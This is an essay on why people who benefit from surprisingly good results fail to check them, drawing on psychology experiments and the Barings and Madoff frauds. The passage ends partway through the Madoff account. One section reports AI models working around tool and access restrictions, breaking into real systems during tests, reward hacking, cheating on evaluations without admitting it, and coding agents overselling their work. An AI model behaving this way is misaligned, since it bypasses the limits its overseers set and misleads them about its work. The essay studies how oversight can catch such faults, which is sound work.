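# Why beneficiaries fail to question favorable anomalies, and what that means for AI oversight

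## Favorable anomalies and why a beneficiary might not question them

A favorable anomaly is a result that is better than one would expect from the known facts. Suppose a bank runs ten trading departments of similar size in similar markets, and one reports three times the normal profit for two years running. Its staff, clients and permitted trades don't explain the difference. The department's manager earns a larger bonus and the shareholders a larger dividend. They are beneficiaries, meaning people or organizations that gain from a result, whether or not they know how it came about. The manager is also an overseer, someone with the duty and the power to check another's work. If the profits are false, people will find out, if at all, through a detection channel, such as a tip from a clerk, an audit, or a change of staff that puts the books in front of a newcomer.

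The manager asks nothing about the profit for two years, though a loss of the same size would probably have brought an inquiry within days. At least four things could each explain this: motivated reasoning, willful blindness, limited attention and skilled concealment. They call for different remedies, so a bank that chooses the wrong one may not fix the problem.

### Four explanations for silence

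The manager may have found a way to accept the profits through motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by a standard that shifts with the conclusion one would like, often without noticing. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) proposed that people bring one of two kinds of goal to a question. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, and they call up the beliefs and rules of inference they consider most appropriate. People with a directional goal want a particular answer, and they call up the beliefs and rules most likely to yield it. They then build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and having that case makes them think they have been fair, which Kunda calls an "illusion of objectivity". The manager asks "Is this team unusually good?", remembers some clever trades, and never notices that asking "Could these profits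 be false?" would have brought different memories to mind.

On this account, people reach the conclusion they want only if they can construct a reasonable-looking justification for it, so they should accept a windfall when they have a plausible explanation and question it when they don't. Kunda also reports that people scrutinized implausible evidence about as critically as threatening evidence. Surprise at a favorable anomaly should therefore encourage scrutiny, even as the benefit discourages it. It seems to follow that profits of ten times the norm would be harder to accept than profits of three times the norm, and that people become less likely to question a windfall the longer it lasts, since the surprise fades while the benefit continues.

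An old objection is that the manager may simply expect the team to do well, perhaps on good evidence, and people reasonably scrutinize evidence less when it fits what they already believe. Kunda concedes that this could explain many individual experiments, but argues that it cannot explain the whole body of work, because the few researchers who tried to rule out prior beliefs got similar results. In a real bank, expecting a team to do well and wanting it to are nearly inseparable, because the person who gains from the team's success is often the person who picked it.

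If motivated reasoning is the cause, the obvious remedy is a judge who does not share the gain. Kunda's review also points to less demanding ones. People who expect to justify their judgments to others reason more carefully, but only if they know this before they see the evidence. Those experiments mostly involved people with no stake in the answer, so it is unclear how well the result applies to someone with a bonus at risk. A finding about partisans is closer to the manager's situation. Telling them to be objective about studies that supported or contradicted their views did not remove their bias, but asking them how they would have judged the same study had it come out the other way eliminated it.

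A different problem arises when a manager suspects the truth and deliberately avoids confirming it, which the law calls willful blindness. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011, text on FindLaw), a patent case, the US Supreme Court set two requirements for willful blindness: the defendant must think that something is very likely true, and must deliberately do something to avoid finding out. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, had copied all but the cosmetic features of a French company's deep fryer, using a model sold overseas that had no US patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents, but did not tell him that it had copied the design. The lawyer missed the patent and wrote a reassuring letter, and Pentalpha began selling the fryer. The Court found enough evidence that Pentalpha met both requirements.

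The Court's test for willful blindness is narrower than the everyday meaning. It excludes people who are reckless, meaning they know of a substantial and unjustified risk and carry on, and people who are negligent, meaning they should have known of the risk but did not. The lower court had accepted "deliberate indifference" to a known risk, but the Supreme Court rejected that standard, partly because it required no active effort to avoid knowing. A manager who merely never asks would therefore fall outside the doctrine, though one who cancels an audit after hearing a rumor might fall within it. Where there is willful blindness, we should expect to find some such act, and the remedy is liability, which removes the advantage of not knowing. Liability does much less against motivated reasoning, because a manager who sincerely believes the profits are genuine has no suspicion to act on.

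Limited attention can keep a manager from questioning a good result even when the manager has no wish to believe it. Kunda summarizes the economist Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing: people decide how good an option they need and stop searching once they find one that meets that level. Simon was writing about choices among alternatives, so applying the idea to oversight is an inference, though a natural one. A profit above target already meets the required level, so the manager may look no further. Losses, complaints and missed deadlines fill the manager's week, and nothing prompts the manager to check a department that has none of them. The remedy is for the bank to routinely sample and inspect a fixed share of accounts, regardless of their results.

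Finally, the manager may have looked hard and found forged trade confirmations that would have fooled anyone. A more independent or more frightened manager would have done no better. The bank needs evidence that the traders cannot alter, such as a balance obtained directly from the exchange.

An investigator could sort these cases if they could establish whether the overseer examined the result, and whether a person with nothing to gain, in the same job with the same documents and hours, would have caught the fault.

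| Explanation | Did the overseer examine the result? | Would a disinterested person in the post have caught it? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated reasoning | Yes, and accepted a weak explanation | Probably | Independent judges |
| Willful blindness | No, and took steps to avoid doing so | Probably, by asking the avoided question | Liability |
| Limited attention | No, because nothing prompted it | Probably not | Routine sampling |
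| Skilled concealment | Yes, and found nothing wrong | No | Better instruments |

Comparing how an organization treats good and bad news cannot separate motivated reasoning from limited attention, because both predict that people check losses sooner. Separating them requires changing who gains from a result while keeping the result the same. Experimenters can do this in a laboratory, but a historian studying a bank collapse, such as that of Barings in 1995, usually cannot. The explanations can also combine, since an overseer who wants to believe the figures can be fooled by a worse forgery.

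### Why the explanations are hard to separate afterward

Beneficiaries' testimony is of limited help in explaining why they did not question an anomaly. After a scandal, they have a strong incentive to claim that the deception was impossible to detect, and a willfully blind beneficiary has made sure that few records contradict this claim. A beneficiary who engaged in motivated reasoning may be sincere but wrong, since Kunda argues that people do not realize their goals have shaped their search for evidence.

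Investigators already know the outcome when they judge whether a warning should have been noticed. In experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who knew the outcome of an episode rated it as more likely than people who did not, even when told to ignore what they knew. This hindsight bias would make almost any overlooked warning seem obvious. Attempts to repeat the original study have had mixed results, so the size of the bias is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success, from 2021 with 890 participants in the relevant experiment, and two failures, one of them a preregistered study from 2025. Guarding against the bias takes little effort in any case. Kunda cites a later Fischhoff experiment in which warning people about the bias did nothing, but asking them to explain how the opposite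 outcome could have occurred reduced it. For the bank, investigators would ask how many departments with extraordinary profits turned out to be honest, and whether those departments showed the same warning signs.

Selection is probably the more serious problem, because nobody can study a fraud that nobody has found. If *F* is the event that a firm commits fraud, then

Pr(*F*) = Pr(*F* and caught) / Pr(caught | *F*).

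The numerator is on public record, but the denominator, the share of frauds that come to light, has to be estimated. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) did this in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* by studying the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal of 2001. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large listed US companies. After it collapsed, its former clients had new auditors, and journalists and short sellers searched them for similar frauds. Dyck and colleagues compared how often frauds already under way came to light at these companies and at others. Suppose, with invented figures, that 6 in 100 former Andersen clients had a fraud exposed, against 2 in 100 other companies. If both groups had cheated equally often, and the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud, then ordinary scrutiny catches one fraud in three.

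Dyck and colleagues' best estimate is 0.33, or about one in three, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. It is the average of their results for frauds that auditors exposed and for restated accounts. Their estimates were higher for securities fraud of all kinds (0.47) and for accounting cases in which the US securities regulator took enforcement action (0.52). The extra scrutiny surely missed some frauds, which would make the true share of frauds detected lower. The true share would be higher if Andersen's clients had already been more dishonest than other firms, but Dyck and colleagues cite earlier comparisons that found no such difference. They also count alleged fraud, since nearly all such cases settle before a court rules on intent.

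Frauds that never become public are unlikely to resemble those that do. A manager who asks an awkward question in the first week may stop a fraud before it is large enough for anyone to write about, and the best-concealed frauds have not been discovered. Well-known cases therefore include too many beneficiaries who failed to ask questions and too few concealers who made no mistakes. These cases can show how beneficiaries come to stay silent, but they are a poor guide to how often each explanation is correct.

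### The same problem with AI systems

The developer or user of an AI system can end up in the bank manager's position. A misaligned action is something an AI system does that its developer or user did not intend and would reject if they understood it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds that the company observed in its Claude models. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching pages, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. The last kind is the most relevant here, because a person who wanted the data could be pleased to receive it and have no reason to wonder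 how Claude got it.

Reward hacking is scoring well on a measure of success without doing the task the measure stands for. Developers train AI systems by reinforcing behavior that scores well, and Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, notes that most of these scores are proxies, with user ratings standing in for helpful conversation and automatic tests for working code. In an early example, a simulated claw meant to grab a ball learned to hover in front of it, so that a human observer thought it had succeeded. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking, where the exploit targets the measurement, from the broader specification gaming, where a system satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving what people wanted.

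A high score that comes from reward hacking is a favorable anomaly. The developer who hoped for a capable model is both the beneficiary and the overseer, and any of the four explanations might account for a failure to question the score. Concealment can occur here even if no person or machine set out to hide anything, because training favors whatever passes the check, so the faults that survive will tend to be ones the check cannot detect. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reports that every model examined for cheating attempted it some of the time, though the paper's use of "cheating" does not necessarily imply an intent to deceive. The overseer may experience such work as success. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes hard projects that seemed to be going well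 and later turned out to have gone much worse, though this is one heavy user's experience on unusually difficult tasks and not a measured rate.

AI systems differ from the bank's traders in two ways that matter for oversight. First, one model can repeat the same fault across thousands of tasks. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) used a language model to judge 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. In the public part of the data, 1.8% of sessions contained severe overselling, meaning that the agent gave a seriously misleading account of how complete or well tested its work was. At that rate, a company that ran 10,000 similar sessions could expect about 180 such cases. Repetition also makes a fault easier to find. A random sample of 200 of those sessions would have roughly a 97% chance of including at least one case. If a trader had hidden losses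 in one of 10,000 accounts, a random sample of 200 accounts would have only a 2% chance of including it. The reviewer would still have to recognize the fault on seeing it, which is the harder part.

The second difference is that a developer can log everything an AI system does, including each command and its output. These logs are better evidence than the system's own account. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, described it as wrong less than half the time, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. Logs also reduce the selection problem, because an investigator can sample from all the work instead of starting with the cases someone happened to catch. But logs help only if somebody reads them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 stored test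 runs, which the company began in July 2026 after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. In about a day, the review found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. The records of the earliest case had been available since April.

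## Laboratory experiments on how people check good and bad news

An experimenter can show two groups the same result and arrange for only one group to welcome it. If the groups then check the result differently, their wishes may be the reason. But they may also differ in what they expected to see, and it is sensible to look harder at a result that seems unlikely. The distinction matters because replacing a bank manager who wants the profits to be real achieves little if the replacement also expects them to be real.

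### A test strip that never changed color

In a experiment published in 1992 by the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez, people took what they believed was a test for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. They put a drop of saliva on a strip and watched to see if it turned green. Some had heard that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed color, so the first group got good news and the second got bad news. According to the psychologist Dan Gilbert's summary in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, people waited a lot longer before accepting the bad news.

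Ditto and Lopez also asked people to judge a student's intelligence from unflattering information, which they read one card at a time until they had reached a firm conclusion. People who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while those who liked the student kept reading in search of something good.

The strip experiment varied what a blank strip meant, but this changed how surprising it was as well as how welcome. Most people who feel well expect to be healthy. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of people have the deficiency, and that a strip that is going to turn green has an 80% chance of doing so within 20 seconds. Someone who doesn't care about the outcome looks at a strip that is still white after 20 seconds. If green means healthy, the chance that this person has the deficiency is

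0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 0.21.

A slow strip is still a much likelier explanation than illness, so it makes sense to keep watching. If green means deficient, the chance is

(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95) ≈ 0.01,

and there is little reason to go on. A person with no wishes at all would therefore wait longer for the bad news, as Ditto and Lopez's participants did. The experiment shows that people check good and bad news unequally, but not that hope or fear makes them do so.

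### Rules that people hoped were false

*Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (Dawson, Gilovich and Regan, 2002) is a better attempt to isolate the effect of what people want to believe. In the Wason task, four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and they show E, K, 4 and 7. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Typically only about 20% of people get this right. Many turn over the 4, which cannot break the rule, instead of the 7.

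Dawson and colleagues gave 44 Cornell undergraduates a questionnaire that classed each as high or low in "emotional lability", roughly how strong and changeable their emotions were. They then randomly assigned each student to test one of two rules about a group of monks and rabbis: that everyone high in lability had died early, or that everyone low in lability had. To test the rule, each student had to pick two of four cards, which showed a person with high lability, one with low lability, one who died early and one who died late.

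Of the 24 students whose own type was linked to early death by the rule, 11 (46%) picked the right cards, compared with 2 of the other 20 (10%). Nearly all the difference came from the "late death" card, the equivalent of the 7. The samples were small, and a simple 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 12 to 60 percentage points.

Neither the rule nor the student's type made a significant difference on its own, so one rule sounding sillier than the other can't explain the result. Students may still have doubted the threatening rule because of what they knew about themselves, such as good health or long-lived relatives with a similar temperament. Doubt alone can help, since Dawson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people did better at the task after learning to suspect that the rule was false. But the students had received their classification only minutes before,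 so they had little time to gather evidence against it. The experiment therefore probably shows an effect of not wanting something to be true.

In a second study, 80 students tested stereotypes they had suggested themselves, such as "All women are bad drivers". Of the 31 who tested an unflattering stereotype about their own group, 16 solved the task (52%), compared with 8 of the other 49 (16%). The experimenters could not randomize group membership, so members might have done better because they knew more counterexamples. Dawson and colleagues checked this by looking at flattering stereotypes, and members did no better than non-members on those.

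That check also gave no real sign that good news lowered scrutiny, although bad news raised it well above its usual low level. Students who tested a flattering rule about their own group succeeded 14% of the time. Those who tested a rule about someone else's group succeeded 20% of the time if it was flattering and 16% if it was not. But only 14 students tested a flattering rule about their own group, and success rates were already so low that they had little room to fall, so a modest drop in scrutiny could easily have gone unnoticed.

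If the pattern holds outside the laboratory, a manager who profits from a strange result checks it about as poorly as someone with no stake in it. Taking away the manager's bonus would then improve the checking less than one might hope. The bank would do better to find a reviewer who stands to lose if the profits are false.

How well the finding generalizes is uncertain. *The Wished-For Always Wins Until the Winner Was Inevitable All Along* used a variant of the card task with political claims, just before or just after the 2012 US presidential election. The results depended jointly on people's ideology, which candidate the claim favored and when they took the test. Because the design was so different, these results are weak evidence for or against the original finding.

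### Mistakes that justify keeping the money

Expectations matter less when the task is so simple that nobody could reasonably disagree about the answer. Exley and Kessler (2024) used such tasks alongside harder ones in *Motivated Errors*. In one line of their work, people choose between bundles of payments, and the experimenters sometimes add a payment of zero to a bundle, which doesn't change its value. But a person who wants to keep some money without feeling selfish might treat the longer list as a worse donation.

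*Motivated Errors* reports that, across three sets of experiments with 5,432 subjects, people made addition mistakes when these helped justify a selfish choice. The mistakes disappeared when the experimenters removed the selfish motive. This is the cleanest separation of benefit from surprise in the three experiments, because only the benefit changed while the sums stayed the same, and nobody has a sensible prior belief that adding zero makes a donation smaller.

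Some of the aversion to zeros has nothing to do with selfishness. In an earlier paper, Exley and Kessler (2017) had people consider forty-eight bundles of donations to a charity's state chapters. Listing one more chapter that received nothing made people less likely to choose a bundle, even when both options went to charity. Exley and Kessler suggested that the zero draws attention to how the bundle could have been better. Evidence for a selfish motive therefore has to come from comparing versions in which the chooser can gain with versions in which the chooser cannot.

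The later experiments also covered correlation neglect (treating overlapping evidence as independent) and anchoring (letting an arbitrary number pull one's estimate toward it). Selfish motives made these errors worse in some cases and reduced them in others. Apparently some people can avoid the errors but do so mainly when it suits them. *Motivated Errors* describes them as "acting confused", which leaves open whether they fooled themselves or only wanted an excuse. Liability would mainly deter those who only wanted an excuse.

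Journals have retracted several well-known papers on dishonesty over doubts about their data, so checks of this work are important. In *A Comment on "Motivated Errors" by Exley and Kessler (2024)*, Auer, Ulasik and Holzmeister (2024) reproduced every reported result from the original data and code. However, the code was poorly annotated and some participant-level data were missing, so they could not fully check whether the results hold under other reasonable analyses. Their work confirms the calculations, but a new experiment with a fresh sample would be more convincing.

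### Choosing not to know

People can also protect a benefit by avoiding the evidence, which researchers call strategic ignorance. The standard experiment is a game that Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang published in 2007. One player chose between $6 and $5 for themselves. In one version, the player knew that taking $6 would leave a second player with $1, while taking $5 would give both players $5. About three quarters chose the $5. In another version, the second player's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, and the chooser could find out which for free by clicking a button. About 44% did not click. A 2023 meta-analysis by Linh Vu and colleagues found that about 40% of people choose ignorance in such games.

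Some of these people may have been inattentive, and the economist Zachary Grossman found that far fewer stayed ignorant when they had to choose ignorance actively instead of leaving the button alone. This suggests that an organization can easily reduce ignorance by showing people the awkward information. The law would do little about this kind of ignorance, because a player who faces even odds and leaves a button alone meets neither condition of the Supreme Court's test for willful blindness.

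People who see bad news may also not keep it in mind. The economist Florian Zimmermann found that positive feedback had a lasting effect on people's beliefs, while the effect of negative feedback faded, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The dynamics of motivated beliefs* (2020). He traced this partly to what people recalled. A manager might take a bad audit seriously in March but stop thinking about it by summer. Zimmermann also found that paying people for accurate beliefs reduced the problem.

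### Bias or sensible doubt?

The test strip calculation illustrates the strongest general objection to research on motivated reasoning. Bayes' rule, the correct way to revise a probability given new evidence, implies that a surprising report should make you more suspicious of its source. If a bathroom scale shows that you lost 20 pounds overnight, you should doubt the scale, even if you want to believe it. Edwards and Smith (1996) already treated it as widely accepted that prior beliefs affect how closely people examine an argument, independently of what they want.

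Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand raised this objection in 2020 to studies of political bias. In a typical study, researchers show partisans a piece of research, with its conclusion reversed for half of them, and find that people rate it lower when they dislike the conclusion. But partisans who want different things to be true usually also believe different things. Randomizing the conclusion doesn't separate the effect of what people want from the effect of what they already believe, so the design can't establish that a motive caused the difference in ratings. Some researchers who believe in motivated reasoning share this worry. Kahan, who studies how people defend positions that their own group holds, wrote that many of the methods used are "plainly not valid".

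A similar dispute concerns optimism about personal risks. In the usual experiment, people estimate their chance of suffering some misfortune, learn the average chance, and estimate again. They seem to adjust more when the average is lower than their estimate than when it is higher. Punit Shah and colleagues argued in 2016 that this is a statistical artifact. They simulated unbiased people who updated exactly as Bayes' rule requires, and the method still made them look optimistic. Their five experiments, analyzed in several ways, gave no evidence of optimistic updating. Neil Garrett and Tali Sharot replied in 2017 with three further tests in which the bias still appeared. In 2022, however, a group that included several of Shah's coauthors found the same asymmetry for events that were neither good nor bad, where optimism should play no role. It seems unwise to rely much on this method while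 the disagreement is unresolved.

David Melnikoff and Nina Strohminger (2024) argue instead that wishful thinking and Bayesian reasoning are compatible. They propose that people treat the difference between how good they expected to feel and how good they do feel as additional evidence. Borghi and Shankar (2025), in *A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible"*, find the evidence from the original paper's five experiments compelling, but they could only partly reproduce the results of the fifth because the available code and model details were incomplete. Even if the account is right, a bank manager could reason consistently from a pleasant feeling and still approve false profits.

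*There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases* (Ferman and Finamor, 2025) tested the effect of surprise when the result carried no benefit. Job applicants were about 1.4 percentage points more likely to notice a coding error when it produced a surprising result, on a base of 7.8%. The difference was on the border of statistical significance.

The objection could account for the whole test-strip result, but it explains Dawson and colleagues' first study less well and mistakes about adding zero hardly at all. It is therefore reasonable to believe that benefit affects judgment independently of surprise. However, the best evidence for this concerns people's excuses for keeping money, and the evidence that benefit affects how carefully people check a result is weaker.

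### From student volunteers to professionals

The students in Dawson and colleagues' studies took part for course credit, and the player who left the button alone stood to gain a dollar. Even stakes this small had an effect. A million-dollar bonus might not have a much larger one, because people who receive such bonuses also lose more when they are wrong. The economists Bénabou and Tirole, who treat motivated beliefs as a trade-off between accuracy and desirability, expect such beliefs to respond to both costs and benefits. The net effect would depend on the job. A trader's manager, for example, collects the bonus this year and may have left by the time the losses appear.

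Larger rewards for being right may not help much either. *Cognitive Biases* tested students in Nairobi on four common errors of reasoning, and in one condition the rewards exceeded a month's income. The students spent about 40% longer on the problems but did little better. Dawson and colleagues note that paying people to solve the card task rarely helps, because people who want to get it right still don't think to look for the card that would prove them wrong. The participants did not want to make these errors, so the results do not contradict Zimmermann's finding that paying for accuracy reduces wishful beliefs.

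Professionals have training and procedures that students lack, and either could make them better at catching a convenient error. The limited evidence on this is mostly anecdotal. Charles Taber and Milton Lodge remark in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* that scientists tend to accept findings that support their hypothesis and pick apart those that do not. Researchers writing on Stanford's reproducibility site described how their own coding error had inflated a value in the direction they expected. They blamed time pressure as well as their expectations, and one case cannot show which mattered more.

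These experiments cannot show how often an auditor or a bank manager overlooks a false profit because of a bonus. The participants had no duty to check anyone else's work and no colleagues who might object. They also did not see the same flattering figures every month for years, as a manager may.

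## Barings and Madoff: two frauds whose beneficiaries saw the figures

Between 1992 and February 1995, Nick Leeson, who ran the Singapore futures business of the London merchant bank Barings, reported large profits while losing money. Managers at the bank had a duty to check those profits, which also increased their own bonuses. In New York, Bernard Madoff sent investors statements of invented gains until December 2008, sixteen years after regulators first received a complaint that led to him. In both cases, some of the people who gained had information that did not fit what they had been told. Inquiries and lawsuits have established a good deal about what these people saw, but much less about how they interpreted it.

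### How Leeson turned losses into profits

Barings had authorized Leeson to trade futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. Exchanges in Singapore and Osaka both offered futures on the Nikkei index of Japanese shares, and their prices sometimes differed slightly. Leeson's job was to buy in the cheaper market and sell the same amount in the more expensive one, a trade called arbitrage. A fall in the index would cost him money on one exchange and earn him about as much on the other, so he would keep the price difference whichever way the index moved.

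A trade this safe should not stay very profitable for long, because any bank can copy it, and each one that does narrows the price gap between the two exchanges. Suppose a trader clears £10, an invented figure, on each matched pair of contracts. Earning £10 million in a year would take a million pairs, or about 4,000 every trading day, and a manager could ask whether the exchanges traded enough contracts for that. Yet Barings managers acknowledged at one point that Leeson's arbitrage brought in over 60% of the bank's worldwide derivatives revenue, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), which summarizes the official British inquiry.

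Leeson was really betting on which way Japanese markets would move. According to Outlook India's *Lessons From Leeson*, he hid the bets and their losses in account 88888, which he opened on July 3, 1992, almost as soon as the Singapore office began trading as a member of the exchange. He could make up a profit by recording trades at false prices between this account and the ones London watched. If a visible account sells contracts worth £100 to the hidden account at a recorded price of £110, the visible account shows a £10 gain and the hidden one a £10 loss, and the bank is no richer. Each profit Leeson reported this way added an equal loss to the hidden account, on top of whatever he lost on the bets.

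The Independent, using the inquiry's figures, reported that Leeson lost £21 million in 1993, £93 million in the first half of 1994, £92 million in the second half, and £619 million in the first two months of 1995. Barings had thought he was "a turbo arbitrageur".

### Warnings that reached London

From the beginning, Leeson controlled both the trading and the back office, which records trades and settles the payments for them. Banks normally keep the two separate so that a dishonest trader has to deceive a clerk who answers to someone else. This separation can fail, as it did in 2008 when a Société Générale trader who knew the bank's back office well hid far larger bets than Leeson's. But Leeson's clerks answered to him, and according to documents quoted by The Independent, he gave them standing instructions to shred one copy of the hidden account's paperwork and hand him the other. He also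 reportedly falsified information for the external auditor, Coopers & Lybrand.

Barings' internal auditors noticed the problem in August 1994 and recommended that Leeson give up the back office. The bank did not carry out the recommendation, as Kenneth Clarke, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, told Parliament when he presented the inquiry's findings (Hansard, 1995). Acting on it quickly would probably have saved the bank. Leeson lost about £114 million between the start of 1993 and the middle of 1994, roughly a third of the group's recorded capital, but more than 80% of the eventual losses came after that.

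Cash was the hardest warning to overlook, because the London office had to supply it. Exchanges make traders put down a deposit, called margin, and pay in more whenever prices move against them. In genuine arbitrage, the payments on one exchange roughly match the receipts on the other, so the business should need little money beyond the deposits. But the Singapore office kept asking for more, and London sent it without independently checking the requests or trying to match them to known trades. Just before the collapse, the funding had reached twice the group's capital.

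Clarke said that managers in London seem generally to have believed that Barings was lending this money to clients so that they could trade. If so, the bank had lent clients more than £300 million against only about £31 million of collateral. That should have worried the managers too, yet the bank's credit committee never formally reviewed the loans. Both of the managers' reassuring explanations for the Singapore business, arbitrage and client lending, conflicted with the figures. The arbitrage needed too much cash, and the clients had put up too little collateral.

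London also had more direct evidence. Michael Lim and Nicky Tan, who wrote a separate report for the Singapore government, found that Baring Securities, the group's securities arm, received details of margin calls on all of the Singapore trades every day, according to *Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report*. Clarke said some information about the hidden account was available in London but that nobody analyzed it. No one at the bank accepted responsibility for Leeson's activities at any time in 1994.

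Concern inside the bank grew. The group treasurer, Anthony Hawes, visited Singapore on February 6, 1995, because of a position that nobody could reconcile, and the head of the Singapore office had by then accepted that Leeson should not handle settlements as well as trading. But Leeson had bet that Japanese shares would rise and that markets would stay calm, and from mid-January share prices fell, at times sharply. At one point in early February he had won back the year's losses. Then every market he had bet on turned against him, and a quarter of the total loss came on a single day. He left Singapore on February 23, his colleagues found the losses, and administrators took over the bank on February 26. Some beneficiaries were getting close to the truth, but none exposed the fraud in time to save the bank.

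### Why nobody at Barings asked

Barings' draft accounts for 1994 showed a pre-tax profit of £102 million, after the group had set aside another £102 million for bonuses. Leeson hid losses of £185 million that year, so the group had really earned about £19 million before bonuses, less than a fifth of the bonuses it planned to pay. The Independent pointed out that Barings paid out half its profits in bonuses every year and that its only active shareholders were its own directors and employees. A charitable foundation owned most of the shares. The people best placed to question the profits therefore shared in them, and no powerful outside owner was pressing them to ask. Gordon Brown, the opposition's finance spokesman, complained in Parliament that some managers had insisted on their share of £95 million in bonuses even after the collapse.

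Motivated reasoning would explain this behavior well. The managers had a flattering explanation for the profits (a brilliant trader) and a routine one for the cash (loans to clients), and they tested neither. The inquiry concluded that they should have seen the profits as abnormal long before the collapse. Kunda's account implies that profits this surprising should have prompted some scrutiny, but the profits had built up over two years, which gave people time to get used to them.

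Ignorance explains it nearly as well. The Singapore inspectors blamed "institutional incompetence" and senior executives' lack of understanding of futures, according to Reuters' *Singapore inspector's report on Barings Bank heavily criticises management* (1995). The Reserve Bank of Australia suggested that the authorized business hid the unauthorized trading well. The authorized business involved very large positions on exchanges in two countries, and four Barings subsidiaries that sometimes counted as clients and sometimes as part of the bank. Large volumes, profits and demands for cash could all look normal to someone who did not understand margin.

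People with no share in the bonus pool also missed the fraud. Coopers & Lybrand's Singapore office judged the controls satisfactory, even though one man ran both trading and settlement. The Bank of England accepted the managers' explanation for the profits, and the inquiry thought it was entitled to do so. Lord Eatwell, an opposition peer, complained in the House of Lords that the Bank had not made a site visit to Barings in three years (Hansard (1995)). A manager with no bonus at stake but the same weak grasp of futures might have done no better than Barings' actual managers.

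Limited attention could explain the silence about the profits, but it explains the silence about the cash less well, because somebody in London had to keep sending the money. Leeson's constant lying is not a sufficient explanation either, because the lies would not have survived much checking. According to Clarke, managers who examined the information behind the funding requests should have discovered that it was meaningless.

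The case for willful blindness mostly concerns the last few months. After the external auditors found a discrepancy, certain senior executives tried to hinder the investigation into it, according to a statement from Singapore's finance ministry. The inspectors also wrote that some executives' claims raised a strong inference that key managers had been "grossly negligent, or wilfully blind and reckless to the truth". That inference doesn't establish willful blindness, because it allows for negligence, and negligence and recklessness both fall short of the US Supreme Court's test. Ron Baker, Leeson's manager, told members of Parliament that senior management had conspired with Leeson "either knowingly or unknowingly", The Independent reported, so his testimony doesn't settle the question either.

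Leeson declined to cooperate with the British inquiry, and legal obstacles kept it from seeing some of the Singapore documents. The bonuses probably made managers readier to accept stories they were not equipped to test. But weak understanding and unclear responsibility might have caused the disaster even without the bonuses.

### Madoff's returns and the strategy behind them

Madoff had a well-known market-making business, which bought and sold shares for other brokers' customers. He also claimed to manage investments, but he made few, if any, trades for these clients and paid withdrawals with other clients' money. This is a Ponzi scheme, and it lasts only as long as enough new money comes in.

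Madoff told clients that he used a strategy called split-strike conversion, which involved buying a basket of shares that closely tracked the S&P 100, an index of large US companies, and using options to limit both losses and gains. The strategy limits losses by buying put options, which give their owner the right to sell at a fixed price. It also involves selling call options, which give the buyer the right to buy at a fixed price, so the seller collects a fee but gives up any gain above that price.

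Imagine that the options limit both losses and gains to 3% a month. If the index returns *r* in a given month, the investor receives, ignoring the cost of the options,

max(−3%, min(*r*, 3%)).

When the index falls by 10%, the investor loses 3%, and when it falls by 1%, the investor loses 1%. The options reduce the loss in the worst months but do not turn losses into gains. If the index has a 40% chance of falling each month, independent of other months, the chance of a full year without a losing month is 0.6¹², or about 1 in 460.

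Madoff reported unusually steady gains for many years. A hedge fund manager who complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, in 2003 noted that the returns had shown no correlation with the stock market for over ten years. A basket of shares chosen to track the index should have risen and fallen with it. Madoff could have avoided losses by selling everything just before each fall, and a 2001 article did remark on his "astonishing ability to time the market". But that would have required extraordinary foresight, which the strategy did not explain and nobody else could copy.

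Analysts at one firm that had invested with Madoff worked out from public information that the options exchange handled too few contracts to account for the trades he claimed. He might have arranged the options privately, but the analysts could not imagine who would have taken the other side of such enormous deals.

### The checks the SEC did not make

After Madoff's arrest, the SEC's inspector general investigated how the agency had missed the fraud. In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, Kotz (2009) told the Senate that the SEC had received six substantive complaints since June 1992 and knew of two articles from 2001 that questioned the steadiness of Madoff's returns. The first complaint concerned a Madoff associate who offered "100%" safe investments and placed all the money with Madoff. The SEC suspected the associate of running a Ponzi scheme and made sure his customers got their money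 back. It seems not to have considered that Madoff might have taken the money for those repayments from other clients.

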